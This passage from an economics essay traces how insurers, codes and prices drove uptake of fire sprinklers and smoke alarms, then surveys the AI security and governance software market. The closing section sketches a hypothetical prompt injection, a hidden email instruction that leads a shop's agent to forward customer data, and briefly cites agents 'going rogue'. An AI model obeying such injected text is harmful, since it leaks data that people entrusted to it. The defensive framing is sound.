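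Many owners needed pushing to install sprinklers. One member, irritated by Atkinson's nagging, suggested that he take a sprinkler with him to the next life for his own protection. Others worried about leaks. The mutuals surveyed plants with sprinklers in 1885 and received 224 replies, which listed 63 leaks. Of these, 43 had done no damage and the rest only a little.

No law required these sprinklers, so they count as insurance-driven demand. Atkinson recalled that only a "very few" manufacturers had installed sprinklers on their own initiative by 1880, but Parmelee's catalogue for 1881 lists 214 plants. Either Atkinson underestimated the number of early buyers, or many of these plants ordered within about a year of his campaign. Dana, who also worked for insurers, calls the insurers' discount "undoubtedly the most powerful factor in the growth of the business".

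### What an installation saved

A mill with 100,000 square feet of floor, insured for $400,000, would need 1,000 sprinkler heads at one per 100 square feet. Before prices jumped during the First World War, a complete installation cost $3 to $4 a head by Dana's estimate, so the owner would pay about $3,500. In 1878 Atkinson's company collected $366,000 in premiums on $43 million of insurance, or about 85 cents per $100. At that rate, the mill's premium would be $3,400 a year.

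The payback period then depends on the discount. The table uses discounts that British insurers offered in the 1880s. Its last two rows are for a building that burns less easily, whose owner pays only 30 cents per $100 for insurance, or $1,200 a year.

| Yearly premium | Discount for sprinklers | Yearly saving | Years to repay $3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,400 | 20% | $680 | 5.1 |
| $3,400 | 50% | $1,700 | 2.1 |
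| $3,400 | 80% | $2,720 | 1.3 |
| $1,200 | 25% | $300 | 11.7 |
| $1,200 | 50% | $600 | 5.8 |

The example leaves out interest and upkeep, which lengthen the payback, and the refunds that mutuals paid, which made the true premium and the saving smaller. It also leaves out the benefit of keeping customers and workers who might be lost after a fire, a loss that fire policies did not usually cover. Even so, the figures explain why sprinklers sold first to cotton mills. The owner of a highly flammable building was already paying a large premium, so a discount could repay the cost of sprinklers within a few years. Where the premium was small, payback could take more than a decade.

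### Lancashire

Parmelee's brother George took the sprinkler to Manchester in 1881. John Wormald, then a surveyor for a Manchester insurer, describes two of the demonstrations in *The introduction to England of automatic fire sprinkler* (1923). George Parmelee fitted six sprinklers in a shed full of shavings and paraffin in the market square at Bolton, a nearby cotton town. The fire brigade's superintendent lit the shed, and three of the sprinklers opened and put the fire out. In March 1882 Parmelee hired an old cotton mill whose floors had soaked up fifty years of oil, and lit a fire on the fourth floor. The guests ran for the stairs, and the sprinklers put the fire out in about three and a half minutes.

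Demonstrations alone brought few orders. George Parmelee saw that mill owners would not buy sprinklers unless their premiums fell, so he spent much of his time on insurers. His first order came through Major Hesketh, a cotton spinner who chaired the small mutual insurer of the Bolton mills. Wormald's employer, the Mutual Fire Insurance Corporation of Manchester, had wider reach. Textile manufacturers had founded it in 1870 in protest at other insurers' rates. Its manager, James Lane, already discounted premiums by 2.5% to 15% for mills with hoses, pumps and similar equipment, and now offered a further 20% for sprinklers.

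Most large British insurers belonged to the tariff companies, which kept to common rates. At first they held back from offering discounts for sprinklers, and a few argued that an insurer's job was to price risks as it found them. They also had reason to dislike a device that cut premiums. But Lane's company was outside their agreement and was taking their customers, so they began to offer discounts too. By 1888, competition had pushed the discount to 80% and more. Wormald thought that too generous on the evidence then available and would have set it at 50%.

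The American carmakers who agreed on a common date for exhaust devices had no such outsider to undercut them, apart from Chrysler during its brief revolt. An outsider would also have had less to offer, because drivers saved almost nothing by buying a cleaner car.

Growth was still slow. No more than twenty factories had Parmelee's system by the end of 1883. By January 1888 the United Kingdom had 338 installations finished or under way, a total Wormald calls "not a very creditable showing". Cotton, wool, flax and jute businesses accounted for 293. The list includes three theatres and no hotels, though four entries are labelled only "miscellaneous".

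A London department store followed later in 1888. Its owner, William Whiteley, had suffered so many serious fires that he could hardly get insurance. He installed 5,609 sprinkler heads with three separate water supplies, and locked the main valves in a burglar-proof safe to prevent tampering. He then got all the insurance he wanted, and Lane's company insured the first £50,000.

### Fires with and without sprinklers

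The main counts from the decades before codes took over are these:

| Date | Installations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1881 | 214 plants in the United States and Canada | Parmelee's catalogue, in Dana |
| 1888 | 338 in the United Kingdom | Wormald |
| By 1900 | 2 to 3 million heads, mostly in American factories | Atkinson |
| 1916 | About 3,000 large American plants, with 1.5 million workers | A factory mutual official |

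Sprinklers also worked. The factory mutuals compared fires in their members' buildings from 1877 to 1887. The average loss was $1,081 in the 205 fires that began in areas with sprinklers and $17,613 in the 759 that began elsewhere. By 1894 the averages were $1,360 and $16,104.

Careful owners may have been the first to install sprinklers, which would exaggerate the difference. But Atkinson's company first asked for them only where workers handled loose cotton or wool, the most flammable part of a mill, which would understate the benefit. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a sixteenfold gap.

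Sprinklers met the conditions that make insurance-driven demand likely. Mill owners bore most of the loss from a fire, fires were common enough for insurers to measure how well sprinklers worked, and inspectors could see whether a mill had them.

### Testing laboratories and standards

A mill owner could not easily judge a sprinkler's quality before a fire, a problem Akerlof described with used cars. Atkinson found that makers of bad fire hose advised owners to hang up cheap hose "to satisfy the insurance inspectors". Inventors took out more than 450 American sprinkler patents between 1872 and the time of Dana's book, and many of the designs were poor.

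In 1884 C. J. H. Woodbury, an engineer working for the factory mutuals, published a comparison of the sprinkler heads then on sale. Two years later he put six sprinklers at a time under the roof of a small building and lit a barrel of wood shavings below. Grinnell's heads opened in about a minute. One rival took more than seven and a half minutes, and another, made by Charles Buell, stuck in three of five tests. The mutuals still had Buell's head on their approved list that year, so their approval did not guarantee that a head would open reliably. Incendia Consulting dates the mutuals' permanent laboratory to 1886. FM Approvals' *More than a century of technical integrity*, the laboratory's own account, credits its founder, John Freeman, with the pipe-size experiments whose results engineers still use to calculate how much water will reach each head.

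The other insurers, known as stock companies because shareholders owned them, were slower. One of their committees praised the sprinkler in 1875, but they did little about it for the next ten years. Their local boards then tested equipment separately, so one board could approve a sprinkler head that another rejected. In 1895 representatives of twenty stock companies met in New York to agree on common installation rules, and the following year they formed the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). Its sprinkler rules, much revised, are now the standard NFPA 13.

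Underwriters Laboratories (now UL) began in 1894 by working on electrical hazards. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, had gone to Chicago to inspect the wiring of the 1893 World's Fair for insurers, and persuaded them to pay for a laboratory. In 1901 the laboratory took over most sprinkler testing for the stock insurance companies. By 1918 their national board approved only 11 sprinkler heads.

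Insurers also checked old equipment. A sprinkler head that had hung from a ceiling for twenty years could look fine even though its parts had stuck together, and few owners would have found out before a fire. When Underwriters Laboratories tested 193 old heads of one discontinued type, 55% failed.

The insurers who funded this work had a reason to be strict because they lost money if a bad sprinkler passed. Cities that wanted to require sprinklers could adopt rules that insurers had already written and tested.

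### Workers, pupils and guests

Sprinklers in mills saved lives as well as property. H. O. Lacount of the factory mutuals told the NFPA's 1916 meeting that only five people had died in fires at the 3,000 plants in thirty-five years (proceedings reprinted in Schulte 2013, *Fire Protection History-Part 182*). That number probably leaves some people out, since an earlier count quoted in Fire Fighting in Canada also gives five factory deaths but excludes four firemen and three people who went back for their belongings. The NFPA's safety committee knew of 34 deaths in all kinds of sprinklered buildings, most of them from explosions or from fires that caught the victim's clothes before any sprinkler could help (Schulte 2013, *Fire Protection History-Part 183*).

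Either way, factories with sprinklers had a far better record than those without. In 1911, 146 workers died at the Triangle shirtwaist factory, on the upper floors of a New York building. Within about a year of the 1916 meeting, fires had killed 13 people at a paper-box factory in Pittsburgh and 12 at a candy factory in Brooklyn. Pennsylvania's chief factory inspector noted that the owner of the Pittsburgh building had fitted the side windows with fire-resistant wired glass to keep out a fire from next door. The owner had not fitted it in the front windows beside the workers' fire escape, and the building had no sprinklers.

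These factories were outside the mutuals' reach. Atkinson thought mutual insurance unsafe in crowded city districts, where a careful owner might have a dangerous neighbour. Many city manufacturers also rented their floors, so the landlord who would have paid for sprinklers did not own the stock and machines they would protect. In 1912 New York State began to require sprinklers in some tall factory buildings, so their later spread in American factories was not purely voluntary.

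Schools had little to gain financially. At the 1916 meeting John Ancona of Eastman Kodak, speaking from memory, listed four cities in New York State that had put sprinklers in school basements. Buffalo had done so in forty or fifty schools. City ordinances required the sprinklers in three of the four cities, and three of the four school boards said they had acted for the children's safety and not to save on insurance. St. Louis had installed none. Its architect, William Ittner, preferred low buildings with wide halls and plenty of exits, so the cities may have differed partly because they disagreed about how to make a school safe. But the one city that installed sprinklers without an ordinance is a rare case of a buyer paying for them mainly to protect other people.

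Hotels and places of entertainment seldom installed sprinklers. Fires killed about 600 people at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre in 1903, 492 at Boston's Cocoanut Grove nightclub in 1942, and 119 at Atlanta's Winecoff Hotel in 1946. None of the three buildings had sprinklers. Ignorance is a poor explanation by 1946, since the NFPA's committee had been urging members to promote sprinklers as life savers for thirty years.

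Hotel owners had little financial reason to install sprinklers. Insurance covered the building, and a guest staying two nights was unlikely to ask about sprinklers. If guests died in a fire, their families could sue, but an owner who had followed a local code that didn't mention sprinklers had a fair defence against a negligence claim. An owner with few assets couldn't have paid damages for a hundred deaths anyway. Theatre owners had more reason to buy, because theatres often burned down. London's Theatre Royal, Drury Lane, installed a hand-operated system of perforated pipes in 1812, after a fire destroyed the previous building, but few other theatres followed.

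### The industry lobbies for a mandate

Sprinkler contractors formed a trade association in 1905. Its successor, the National Fire Sprinkler Association, writes in its history that factories and warehouses had always been the main market and that the industry had grown steadily "under the wing of the insurance industry". The hotel fires of the 1940s gave the industry an argument for selling sprinklers for other kinds of buildings. In 1956 the association hired Edward Reilly, a high school history teacher, to work with its new committee on building codes.

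Reilly targeted the three model codes, templates that American cities and states adopt as law, usually with changes. The association proposed two kinds of rule. One required sprinklers in certain buildings. The other let a builder who installed them save money elsewhere, for instance by putting up a larger building than the code would otherwise allow. Insurers had used the second approach before. *Fire protection's biggest game changers*, by the insurer AXA XL, says that by 1934 the National Board of Fire Underwriters required sprinklers in buildings that exceeded its normal size limits.

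Such an incentive resembles the legal defence that creates demand for site assessments. Builders can choose whether to install sprinklers if the size limit for buildings without them is generous, but the incentive is a mandate in practice if the limit is too tight for any useful building.

By 1969 the association was showing a film about building codes' growing sprinkler requirements for hotels, schools and nursing homes, and about incentives that made sprinklers economical in almost any new design. It later stationed regional managers around the country to promote favourable codes, and paid for some of its programmes with money set aside under agreements with the fitters' union. It says an "extraordinary era of building code gains" in commercial and institutional buildings ended in 1979. The association has an interest in taking credit for those gains, and fatal fires would have moved legislators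 without it. But it probably would not have spent more than twenty years on codes if hotels and schools had been ready to buy sprinklers anyway.

New codes mostly did not apply to existing buildings. In November 1980 a fire at the MGM Grand hotel in Las Vegas killed 85 people. The hotel had sprinklers in some areas but not in the casino, where the fire spread fastest. Nevada later required them in existing high-rise hotels. The association says that year's fires also made owners afraid of lawsuits, because leaving sprinklers out had become hard to justify. So codes may also have increased demand from owners who feared being sued, by changing what a court would regard as reasonable care.

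The federal government used its position as a customer to promote fire safety in hotels. A 1990 law steered official travel and meetings towards hotels with smoke alarms and, in buildings of more than three storeys, sprinklers. Hotels could choose not to install this equipment, but they would lose the government's business.

Sprinklers took even longer to reach nightclubs. In 2003 a fire killed 100 people at the Station nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island. The club had no sprinklers, though Allen had founded the first factory mutual and Grinnell had built his company in the same state. Rhode Island then extended its sprinkler requirements to many existing clubs.

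The association's history gives no installation figures, so we can't tell from it how much faster sales grew once codes applied. Installers worldwide now fit more than 40 million heads a year, over ten times the number American factories had installed by 1900, but that growth also reflects a far larger economy and continued demand from insurers. The change in who bought sprinklers is clearer. Insurance had led the mutuals' mills to install them within about twenty years of Atkinson's campaign, but had led few hotels to do so in seventy years. Sprinklers became common in hotels only as codes began to require or reward them.

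Between 1989 and 1998, American hotels and motels without sprinklers had 9.1 deaths per 1,000 fires, while those with sprinklers had 0.8, according to *U.S. Experience with Sprinklers and Other Fire Extinguish Equipment* (2014). Hotels with sprinklers were probably also newer, with better alarms and exits, so sprinklers don't explain the whole difference. In shops and offices over the same period, the average property loss per fire was $25,000 without sprinklers and $11,700 with them, or 53% less. An owner who counted only the damage to the building would have seen a much smaller benefit than the guests did.

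Sprinklers are still far from universal. They were present in 10% of reported American fires between 2010 and 2014, according to the National Fire Protection Association (2017). That figure includes homes, where most fires happen and few owners have sprinklers. It excludes fires that a sprinkler put out before anyone called the fire brigade.

Insurers have continued to create demand for sprinklers in industry alongside the codes. *Sprinklers and the Insurance Industry* (2015), by the British sprinkler trade association BAFSA, describes insurers as a strong influence on whether industrial and commercial owners install sprinklers. When Britain's standards body published its own sprinkler codes in 1952 and 1979, installers took little notice, because insurers were involved in most installations and had their own rules. Insurers now use the national standard but add their own requirements, and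 owners must meet both to get the insurance discount.

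## Smoke alarms and sprinklers in homes

The factory mutuals' laboratory had tested industrial fire equipment since the 1880s, but it did not approve its first household product, a battery-powered smoke alarm, until 1972. Ten years later, two-thirds of American homes had a smoke alarm, although no law required most of those households to buy one. Manufacturers developed home sprinklers within a few years of the battery alarm, but few homeowners have them.

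### A $38 alarm

The home fire detectors of the 1950s responded to heat, and later tests showed that smoke detectors gave a more reliable warning. Heat detectors were also expensive. In 1974 a federal researcher estimated that protecting a three-bedroom house with them cost $700 to $1,200.

Duane Pearsall ran Statitrol, a Colorado company that made equipment to remove static electricity from printing plants. In the 1960s he and Lyman Blackwell, a consulting engineer, noticed that smoke disturbed an instrument they were using to measure charged air, and they used that effect to build a smoke detector. A speck of radioactive material charged the air in a small chamber so that a current could flow between two electrodes. Smoke weakened the current, and the alarm sounded when the current fell far enough. The detector used so little power that it could run on a household battery. Sears sold it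 in its 1972 catalogue for $37.88, and a buyer could fix it to the ceiling with two screws.

By early 1977, alarms typically sold for $35, and for as little as $25 in discount stores, according to Business Week's *The blazing market for smoke alarms* (1977). By 1989 prices started at $8, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many of County's Homes Still Lack Smoke Detectors*. Consumer prices had roughly tripled since 1972, so after inflation the cheapest alarm cost about a fourteenth as much as Statitrol's original.

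Smoke alarm sales reached about 5 million in 1976, up from 50,000 a year, by Business Week's count. Other estimates put sales at 8 million in 1976 and 12 million in 1977. About 130 companies sold alarms, though only 20 made them. General Electric spent more than $2.5 million on advertising in 1976, and Norelco hired the actor Danny Thomas to tell television viewers to buy an alarm "if not for yourself, for your kids". Statitrol's sales had reached $20 million a year, but Pearsall was negotiating to sell the company because he saw no hope of competing alone with the big household brands.

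### How much came before the law

In 1974 the federal housing department began requiring smoke alarms in new homes with mortgages backed by the Federal Housing Administration. States then added their own rules, which at first applied mostly to new homes.

| Year | Homes with an alarm | Rules around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | About 5% | Almost none |
| 1977 | 22% | Federal mortgage rule; 19 states' codes for new homes |
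| 1980 | 50% | Some rule in at least 28 states, many of them leaving out single-family houses |
| 1982 | 67% | Rules for single-family houses in 16 states (1983) |
| 1984 | 75% | Laws in 38 states by the mid-1980s |
| 1987 | 82% | – |
| 1995 | 93% | Laws in all but seven states by 1999 |

The ownership figures come from CDC's *Prevalence of Smoke Detectors in Private Residences* for the early 1970s, Ahrens's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (2019) for 1977, the Public/Private Fire Safety Council's *Home Smoke Alarms and Other Fire Detection and Alarm Equipment* (2006) for 1980 to 1984, the Los Angeles Times for 1987 and Laurens County's *Smoke Detectors* for 1995. The counts of states come from Business Week, Fire Engineering's *Why Smoke Detectors Don't Fulfill Great Expectations for Saving Lives*, the Council, Laurens County, and Warda and Ballesteros's *Interventions to Prevent Residential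 Fire Injury*. These counts don't all measure the same thing. The Council counted 16 states in 1983, fewer than the 19 Business Week counted in 1977, perhaps because the Council left out rules that covered only new houses.

Smoke alarm ownership rose by 88 percentage points between the early 1970s and 1995, with 62 of those points coming by 1982. The Council, a group of federal agencies and fire-safety organisations, concluded that most households with alarms in 1982 must have chosen them freely. A rough calculation supports this. If the 16 states with alarm rules for houses held a third of the country's households, and all of those had alarms, half the homes in other states would still have needed one to bring the national figure to 67%. If the 16 states held half the country's households, about a third of homes elsewhere would still have needed one.

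Local laws or codes for new homes also required some buyers in the other states to have alarms. But builders were finishing only about 1.5 million homes a year, roughly 2% of the total, so codes for new homes could not have changed the national figure quickly. In 1976 the NFPA added alarms to its model code for homes, but this was technically a recommendation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame*.

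Government still did much to help the market without requiring anyone to buy alarms. Federal researchers sponsored tests of where alarms should go and how well they worked. By 1974 the NFPA had dropped its requirement that households also fit heat detectors, which made protection much cheaper. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal regulator, offered a free booklet on alarms. One West Coast fire department ran radio commercials on the theory that "if it can sell toothpaste, it surely will sell smoke detectors", and Fire Engineering reports that sales soared. Budnick (1984), in *Estimating Effectiveness of State-of-the-Art Detectors and Automatic Sprinklers on Life Safety*, attributes the growth of the 1970s to a combination of better designs, lower costs, aggressive marketing and local laws.

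The poor, the elderly and people who had not finished high school were slower to buy smoke alarms and more likely to die in fires. By the mid-1980s most states had some kind of smoke alarm law, and the Council credits codes with most of the later gains in ownership, including those among higher-risk households. By 2004 only 4% of homes had no alarm, but those homes accounted for 39% of the fires reported to fire departments and nearly half the deaths.

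### Two counties near Washington

Montgomery County, Maryland, ordered owners to fit alarms in every home by July 1978. Neighbouring Fairfax County, Virginia, required them only in new homes. Five years after Montgomery's law, firefighters visited 651 randomly chosen owner-occupied homes in the two counties and tested every alarm. The table is based on the results Warda and Ballesteros report.

| Homes with | Montgomery (all homes) | Fairfax (new homes only) |
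|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 6% | 16% |
| Alarms, but none working | 11% | 14% |
| At least one working alarm | 83% | 70% |

Montgomery's law seems to have raised the share of homes with a smoke alarm by about 10 percentage points and the share with a working one by about 13. Without such a law, 84% of homes in Fairfax had an alarm. Fatal fires and fire deaths also fell further in Montgomery than in Fairfax between the six years before the law and the six years after it.

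The comparison may understate a law's effect, because Fairfax residents could have picked up the idea from Montgomery's publicity and the survey left out tenants, who often depend on a landlord to act. The comparison may also overstate the effect, if Montgomery passed its law because its residents already cared more about fire.

The county hardly enforced the law. Its residents followed the law as they understood it but often got the details wrong, and fewer than half the homes in either county fully met their codes. Homes whose owners believed alarms were compulsory were more likely to have a working one. This kind of mandate is much cheaper to enforce than the one for car exhausts, where owners had money to gain by removing the equipment.

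Around 1980, Fire Engineering raised the concern that apathetic owners who installed alarms only because of a law would not maintain them. The figures from the two counties do not support this. Among homes with an alarm, 12% had none working in Montgomery, compared with 17% in Fairfax.

Many people neglected their alarms, including people who had bought them willingly. CDC, the federal public health agency, surveyed residents of DeKalb County, Georgia, by telephone in 1985 and then inspected only about 46 homes, which it had not chosen at random. Nearly 30% of the alarm owners it visited had alarms that didn't work. Some years later CPSC counted 16 million homes with alarms that would not sound in a fire, more than had no alarm at all. People had let batteries run down, or had disconnected alarms that kept going off when they cooked.

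Many owners also installed only one alarm. In 1993 about a quarter of households with alarms had fewer alarms than floors. Codes brought better alarms. From the late 1980s they required builders to link the alarms in a new home so that all of them sound together. They also called for alarms that run on house current. Ahrens found that wired alarms worked in 94% of fires large enough to set them off, compared with 81% for battery models. So voluntary demand put one cheap alarm in most homes, but mandates did more to make the protection reliable.

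### San Clemente and the model code

Ordinary sprinklers opened too slowly to save people in the room where a fire began, and they needed more water than a house could easily supply. In the late 1970s researchers developed a sprinkler head with a lighter metal link, which melts sooner, so the spray reaches the fire while it is smaller and can control it with less water. Budnick estimated that smoke alarms in every home would cut home fire deaths by nearly 50%, and that adding the new sprinklers would bring the total reduction to about 73%.

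San Clemente, California, became the first American city to require sprinklers in new homes. The International Code Council's *Residential Fire Sprinkler Systems* dates the ordinance to 1982 and credits the city's fire chief, Ronny Coleman. Anaheim had passed a similar law by 1989, and hundreds of other places followed. The 2009 edition of the Council's model code, which most American states use for houses, required sprinklers in all new one- and two-family homes from January 2011.

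California and Maryland adopted the sprinkler requirement statewide. Most other states removed it after home builders objected to the cost, and many also barred their towns from imposing it. Smoke alarms had met far less resistance, partly because at $10 each they gave builders little reason to object.

Without a mandate, few builders installed sprinklers. In 1999, about twenty years after faster sprinkler heads appeared, only 3.4% of fires in one- and two-family homes were in homes with sprinklers, according to figures that Warda and Ballesteros cite. Smoke alarms had reached about 90% of homes within twenty years of the first battery-powered model. A sprinkler mandate for new homes raises the share of homes with sprinklers only slowly, because it doesn't apply to existing houses.

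The International Code Council reports that home fire deaths fall almost to zero in communities that require sprinklers. The council wrote the rule and has an interest in it, and a community could also have few deaths by chance. At the 2009 national rate, a town of 50,000 people would average only one home fire death every two or three years, and most of those deaths would be in older houses.

### What each product offers its buyer

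A family bears most of the harm from a fire in its home, so s, the buyer's share of the harm, is close to 1 for both smoke alarms and sprinklers. Sprinklers cost much more than smoke alarms. A 2008 study cited in the City of Charleston's *Home Fire Sprinklers* put their average cost in a new home at $1.61 per square foot, or $3,220 for a 2,000-square-foot house.

People also buy smoke alarms and sprinklers differently. Anyone can buy a smoke alarm at a supermarket after reading about a fire. Sprinkler pipes are easiest to install while the walls are open, so a builder usually decides whether to include them. That builder will never live in the house and recovers the money only if buyers will pay extra for pipes they can't see. The City of Charleston compares the cost with that of a carpet upgrade or a whirlpool bath, either of which a buyer would notice first in a show home. Builders would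 still install sprinklers if enough buyers asked for them, as they do with expensive kitchens.

Insurers persuaded mill owners to install sprinklers, but they can offer homeowners little. Discounts on home policies are commonly between 5% and 10%, partly because much of the premium covers storms, theft and lawsuits, which sprinklers don't prevent. A 10% discount on a $1,000 premium saves $100 a year, so a homeowner would take 32 years to recover the cost of the sprinklers, whereas a cotton mill could recover it in one to five.

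### Does low uptake mean low value?

Some economists would say that a family that declines sprinklers has judged them not worth the price, and that a mandate only forces it to overpay. Supporters of mandates reply that people underestimate rare dangers, so their choices are weak evidence of what sprinklers are worth. The cost of saving a life provides a rough check on both claims.

A $35 smoke alarm that lasts ten years costs about $5 a year, including batteries. Underwriters Laboratories estimated in 1973 that 18,000 households would need alarms to save one life a year, which at $5 per household is $90,000 per life saved. *Applying Decision Analysis to Determine the Effect of Smoke Detector Laws* (Jensen, Tome and Darby, 1989) estimated $65,000 per life saved for a law requiring alarms.

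Those figures depend on how well alarms work, and careful people may have bought them first. *Smoke Detector Effectiveness And The Value Of Saving A Life* (Garbacz, 1989) used an economic model and found that alarms were only about 9% effective, compared with engineers' estimates of around 50%. That would raise the cost to about $500,000 per life saved. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later estimated that installing alarms in a home without them cuts expected casualties there by about 60% to 71%.

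Installing sprinklers for $3,220 with a 30-year loan at 5% costs about $210 a year. Home fires did $7.6 billion of damage in 2009, or $66 for each of roughly 115 million households. If sprinklers prevented 70% of that damage, their net cost would be about $165 a year. The same fires killed 2,565 people, or one for every 45,000 households. According to the City of Charleston, sprinklers cut the risk of dying in a home fire by about 80%, so 56,000 households would need them to save one life a year.

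A new house is safer than the average home because its smoke alarms are wired. By Ahrens's figures, its residents face about half the average risk of dying in a fire, and sprinklers would cut the remaining risk by about 73%.

| Purchase | Net yearly cost | Homes per life saved each year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, engineers' estimate | $5 | 18,000 | $90,000 |
| Alarm, Garbacz's estimate | $5 | 100,000 | $500,000 |
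| Sprinklers, average home | $165 | 56,000 | $9 million |
| Sprinklers, home with wired alarms | $165 | 123,000 | $20 million |

The alarm rows are in 1970s dollars and the sprinkler rows are in 2008 or 2009 dollars. The calculations leave out injuries, and including them would make both products look better.

Whether these costs are worthwhile depends on what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. Economists infer this from choices such as taking a dangerous job for higher wages. *More Evidence On Smoke Detector Effectiveness* (1991) cites estimates from other studies of $1.6 million to $8.5 million per life in 1986 dollars, or about $3 million to $17 million in 2008 dollars. Alarms cost less per life saved than the bottom of that range, even on Garbacz's estimate. The cost per life saved by sprinklers is within the range for an average home but above it for a new house with wired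 alarms, the kind the model code covers. The low uptake of sprinklers is therefore weak evidence that families misjudge the risk, since many who understood it could still decline.

There is better evidence of misjudgement among people who didn't buy alarms. In a 1982 poll, most of them said they never expected to have a fire. In DeKalb County, 51.5% of those without an alarm said they kept forgetting or putting it off, and 37.8% had no interest or had never thought about it. Only 15.8% mentioned cost. Warda and Ballesteros also describe a trial in five states among high-risk households with no alarm. Some were given an alarm and had it installed, and others got a voucher for a free one. Almost half of those given vouchers never used them. Price can't have been the main obstacle for them, though by then they were among the last households in the country without an alarm.

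The purchases people did make look fairly sensible. *More Evidence On Smoke Detector Effectiveness* infers from alarm buying that households valued a life at $1.4 million to $2.5 million, which overlaps with the lower end of other studies' estimates. Some buyers would have paid more than the price, so the true value may be higher.

Sprinklers have a stronger case for people who cannot respond to an alarm or did not choose the house. In an experiment by Bruck (1999), 85% of 20 children and teenagers slept through a three-minute alarm that woke all 16 adults. Disabled people face two to four times the usual risk of dying in a fire, and a sprinkler can save someone who can't get out. Tenants bear the danger while the landlord would pay for sprinklers, as hotel guests did, and in DeKalb County 24% of those without a smoke alarm said getting one was not their responsibility.

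## Software that secures and governs companies' use of AI

Companies that use AI have reason to buy AI security tools even if no law requires them, because the tools protect them from attackers and from their own systems' mistakes. Companies also buy AI governance platforms, which mainly help them show regulators and customers that they are following the rules. Market reports often combine the two markets, although companies would have much less use for governance platforms if nobody asked to see their records.

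### What each product does

Suppose an online shop gives an AI agent access to its customers' emails and its refund system. A thief sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address. The agent reads the email, mistakes the hidden text for an order from the shop, and obeys. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection. The shop could buy protection at four points:

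1. Before launch, an automated testing tool sends the agent thousands of hostile messages and reports which ones work.
2. An input filter checks each email for hidden instructions before the agent reads it.
3. An agent monitor compares each action with the agent's permissions and stops it from sending customer data outside the company.
4. An output filter searches the agent's replies for card numbers and other private details.

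The shop would pay for the fraudulent refunds and the clean-up, and might lose customers, so it would bear most of the harm that these tools prevent.

According to Gartner, a governance platform starts with an inventory of every AI system a company uses, including AI built into software it bought. The platform then helps the company manage each system's risks, apply the relevant rules and collect evidence for auditors. MarketsandMarkets' *Responsible AI Market* (2026) describes how one vendor, Credo AI, turns legal requirements into automatic checks that a system must pass before it can go into use. MarketsandMarkets estimates that large companies pay $100,000 to $500,000 a year for a platform.

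Governance platforms and agent monitors overlap. Some governance platforms block forbidden actions while a system is running, as monitors do, and monitors' logs can serve as audit evidence.

### Sales of security tools

Gartner (2026) estimated in August that companies would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, 83% more than in 2025. It expects them to spend almost $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028.

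| Segment | 2026 spending ($ million) | Growth in 2026 | Forecast growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 82% | 68% |
| Control of how staff use AI | 433 | 87% | 73% |
| Governance platforms | 275 | 77% | 68% |
| Gateways (checkpoints for traffic to AI models) | 251 | 81% | 71% |
| Other | 1,368 | 84% | 68% |

Governance platforms account for only a tenth of the total, while the three named security segments add up to about $1.2 billion, more than four times as much. The amount companies spend on protecting themselves is uncertain because Gartner does not break down the "other" row, which is nearly half of the total.

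One seller's results suggest that the demand is real. Five quarters after launching its AI security product, Prisma AIRS, the large American security firm Palo Alto Networks had more than 1,000 customers for it (Alspach, 2026, *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks' $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth*). They were paying nearly $170 million a year, an average of at most about $170,000 each. At that price, the product pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of an $8.5 million loss by two percentage points. A large company could plausibly lose that much in one bad breach.

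Prisma AIRS is still a small part of Palo Alto's business. The company's newer security products bring in $9.73 billion a year, according to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026), so AI security makes up less than 2% of that.

Investors expect much more growth, though their funding reflects only what they think buyers will want. HiddenLayer, a start-up in Austin, Texas, raised $100 million to protect AI systems while they run, including agents that write code (Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). On the same day in September, AIR Security announced $50 million for a firewall that checks the plugins and other add-ons agents use (Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*).

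Large security firms have bought many of the start-ups. In 2024, Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence, which tests AI systems by attacking them. Palo Alto bought Protect AI and put its technology into Prisma AIRS. In August 2026 alone, Fortinet acquired Virtue AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026) and the software company Anaconda acquired Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). Palmer's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) describes bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of the year's deals.

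Security firms already have customers who want protection for their AI systems, so they gain by buying a specialist that can supply it. Carmakers in the 1960s, by contrast, had no use for independent companies' exhaust devices because car buyers weren't asking for them.

In Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, KuppingerCole analyst Jonathan Care expects that many of these products will no longer be bought separately. Gateways and AI developers' own safeguards would absorb standalone detectors of prompt injection, and tools that scan models for flaws would become features of larger security products. Care thinks the lasting category will be software that decides, while an agent is working, what the agent may do and on whose behalf. Care compares this to fraud detection, where separate products became one market once buyers wanted a single decision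 at the moment of payment.

If Care is right, companies could end up better protected while spending less on AI security as a distinct product. A start-up founder should worry about that more than about the lack of a mandate. Buyers also have trouble telling useful tools from narrow ones. In *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026), Justin Tibbs of Presidio, which selects and installs technology for other companies, said the firm was trying to work out which young companies it could work with. Presidio has a reputation to protect with its clients, so its choices may help with the quality problem Schneier described for USB sticks.

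### Threats, contracts and rules

Gartner attributes the growth in security spending to attacks and newly found weaknesses in AI systems. It predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit prompt injection or weak controls on what an agent can access. Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, also cites this year's incidents of agents going rogue. He says the number of critical software flaws becoming known each month is nearly seven times last year's average.

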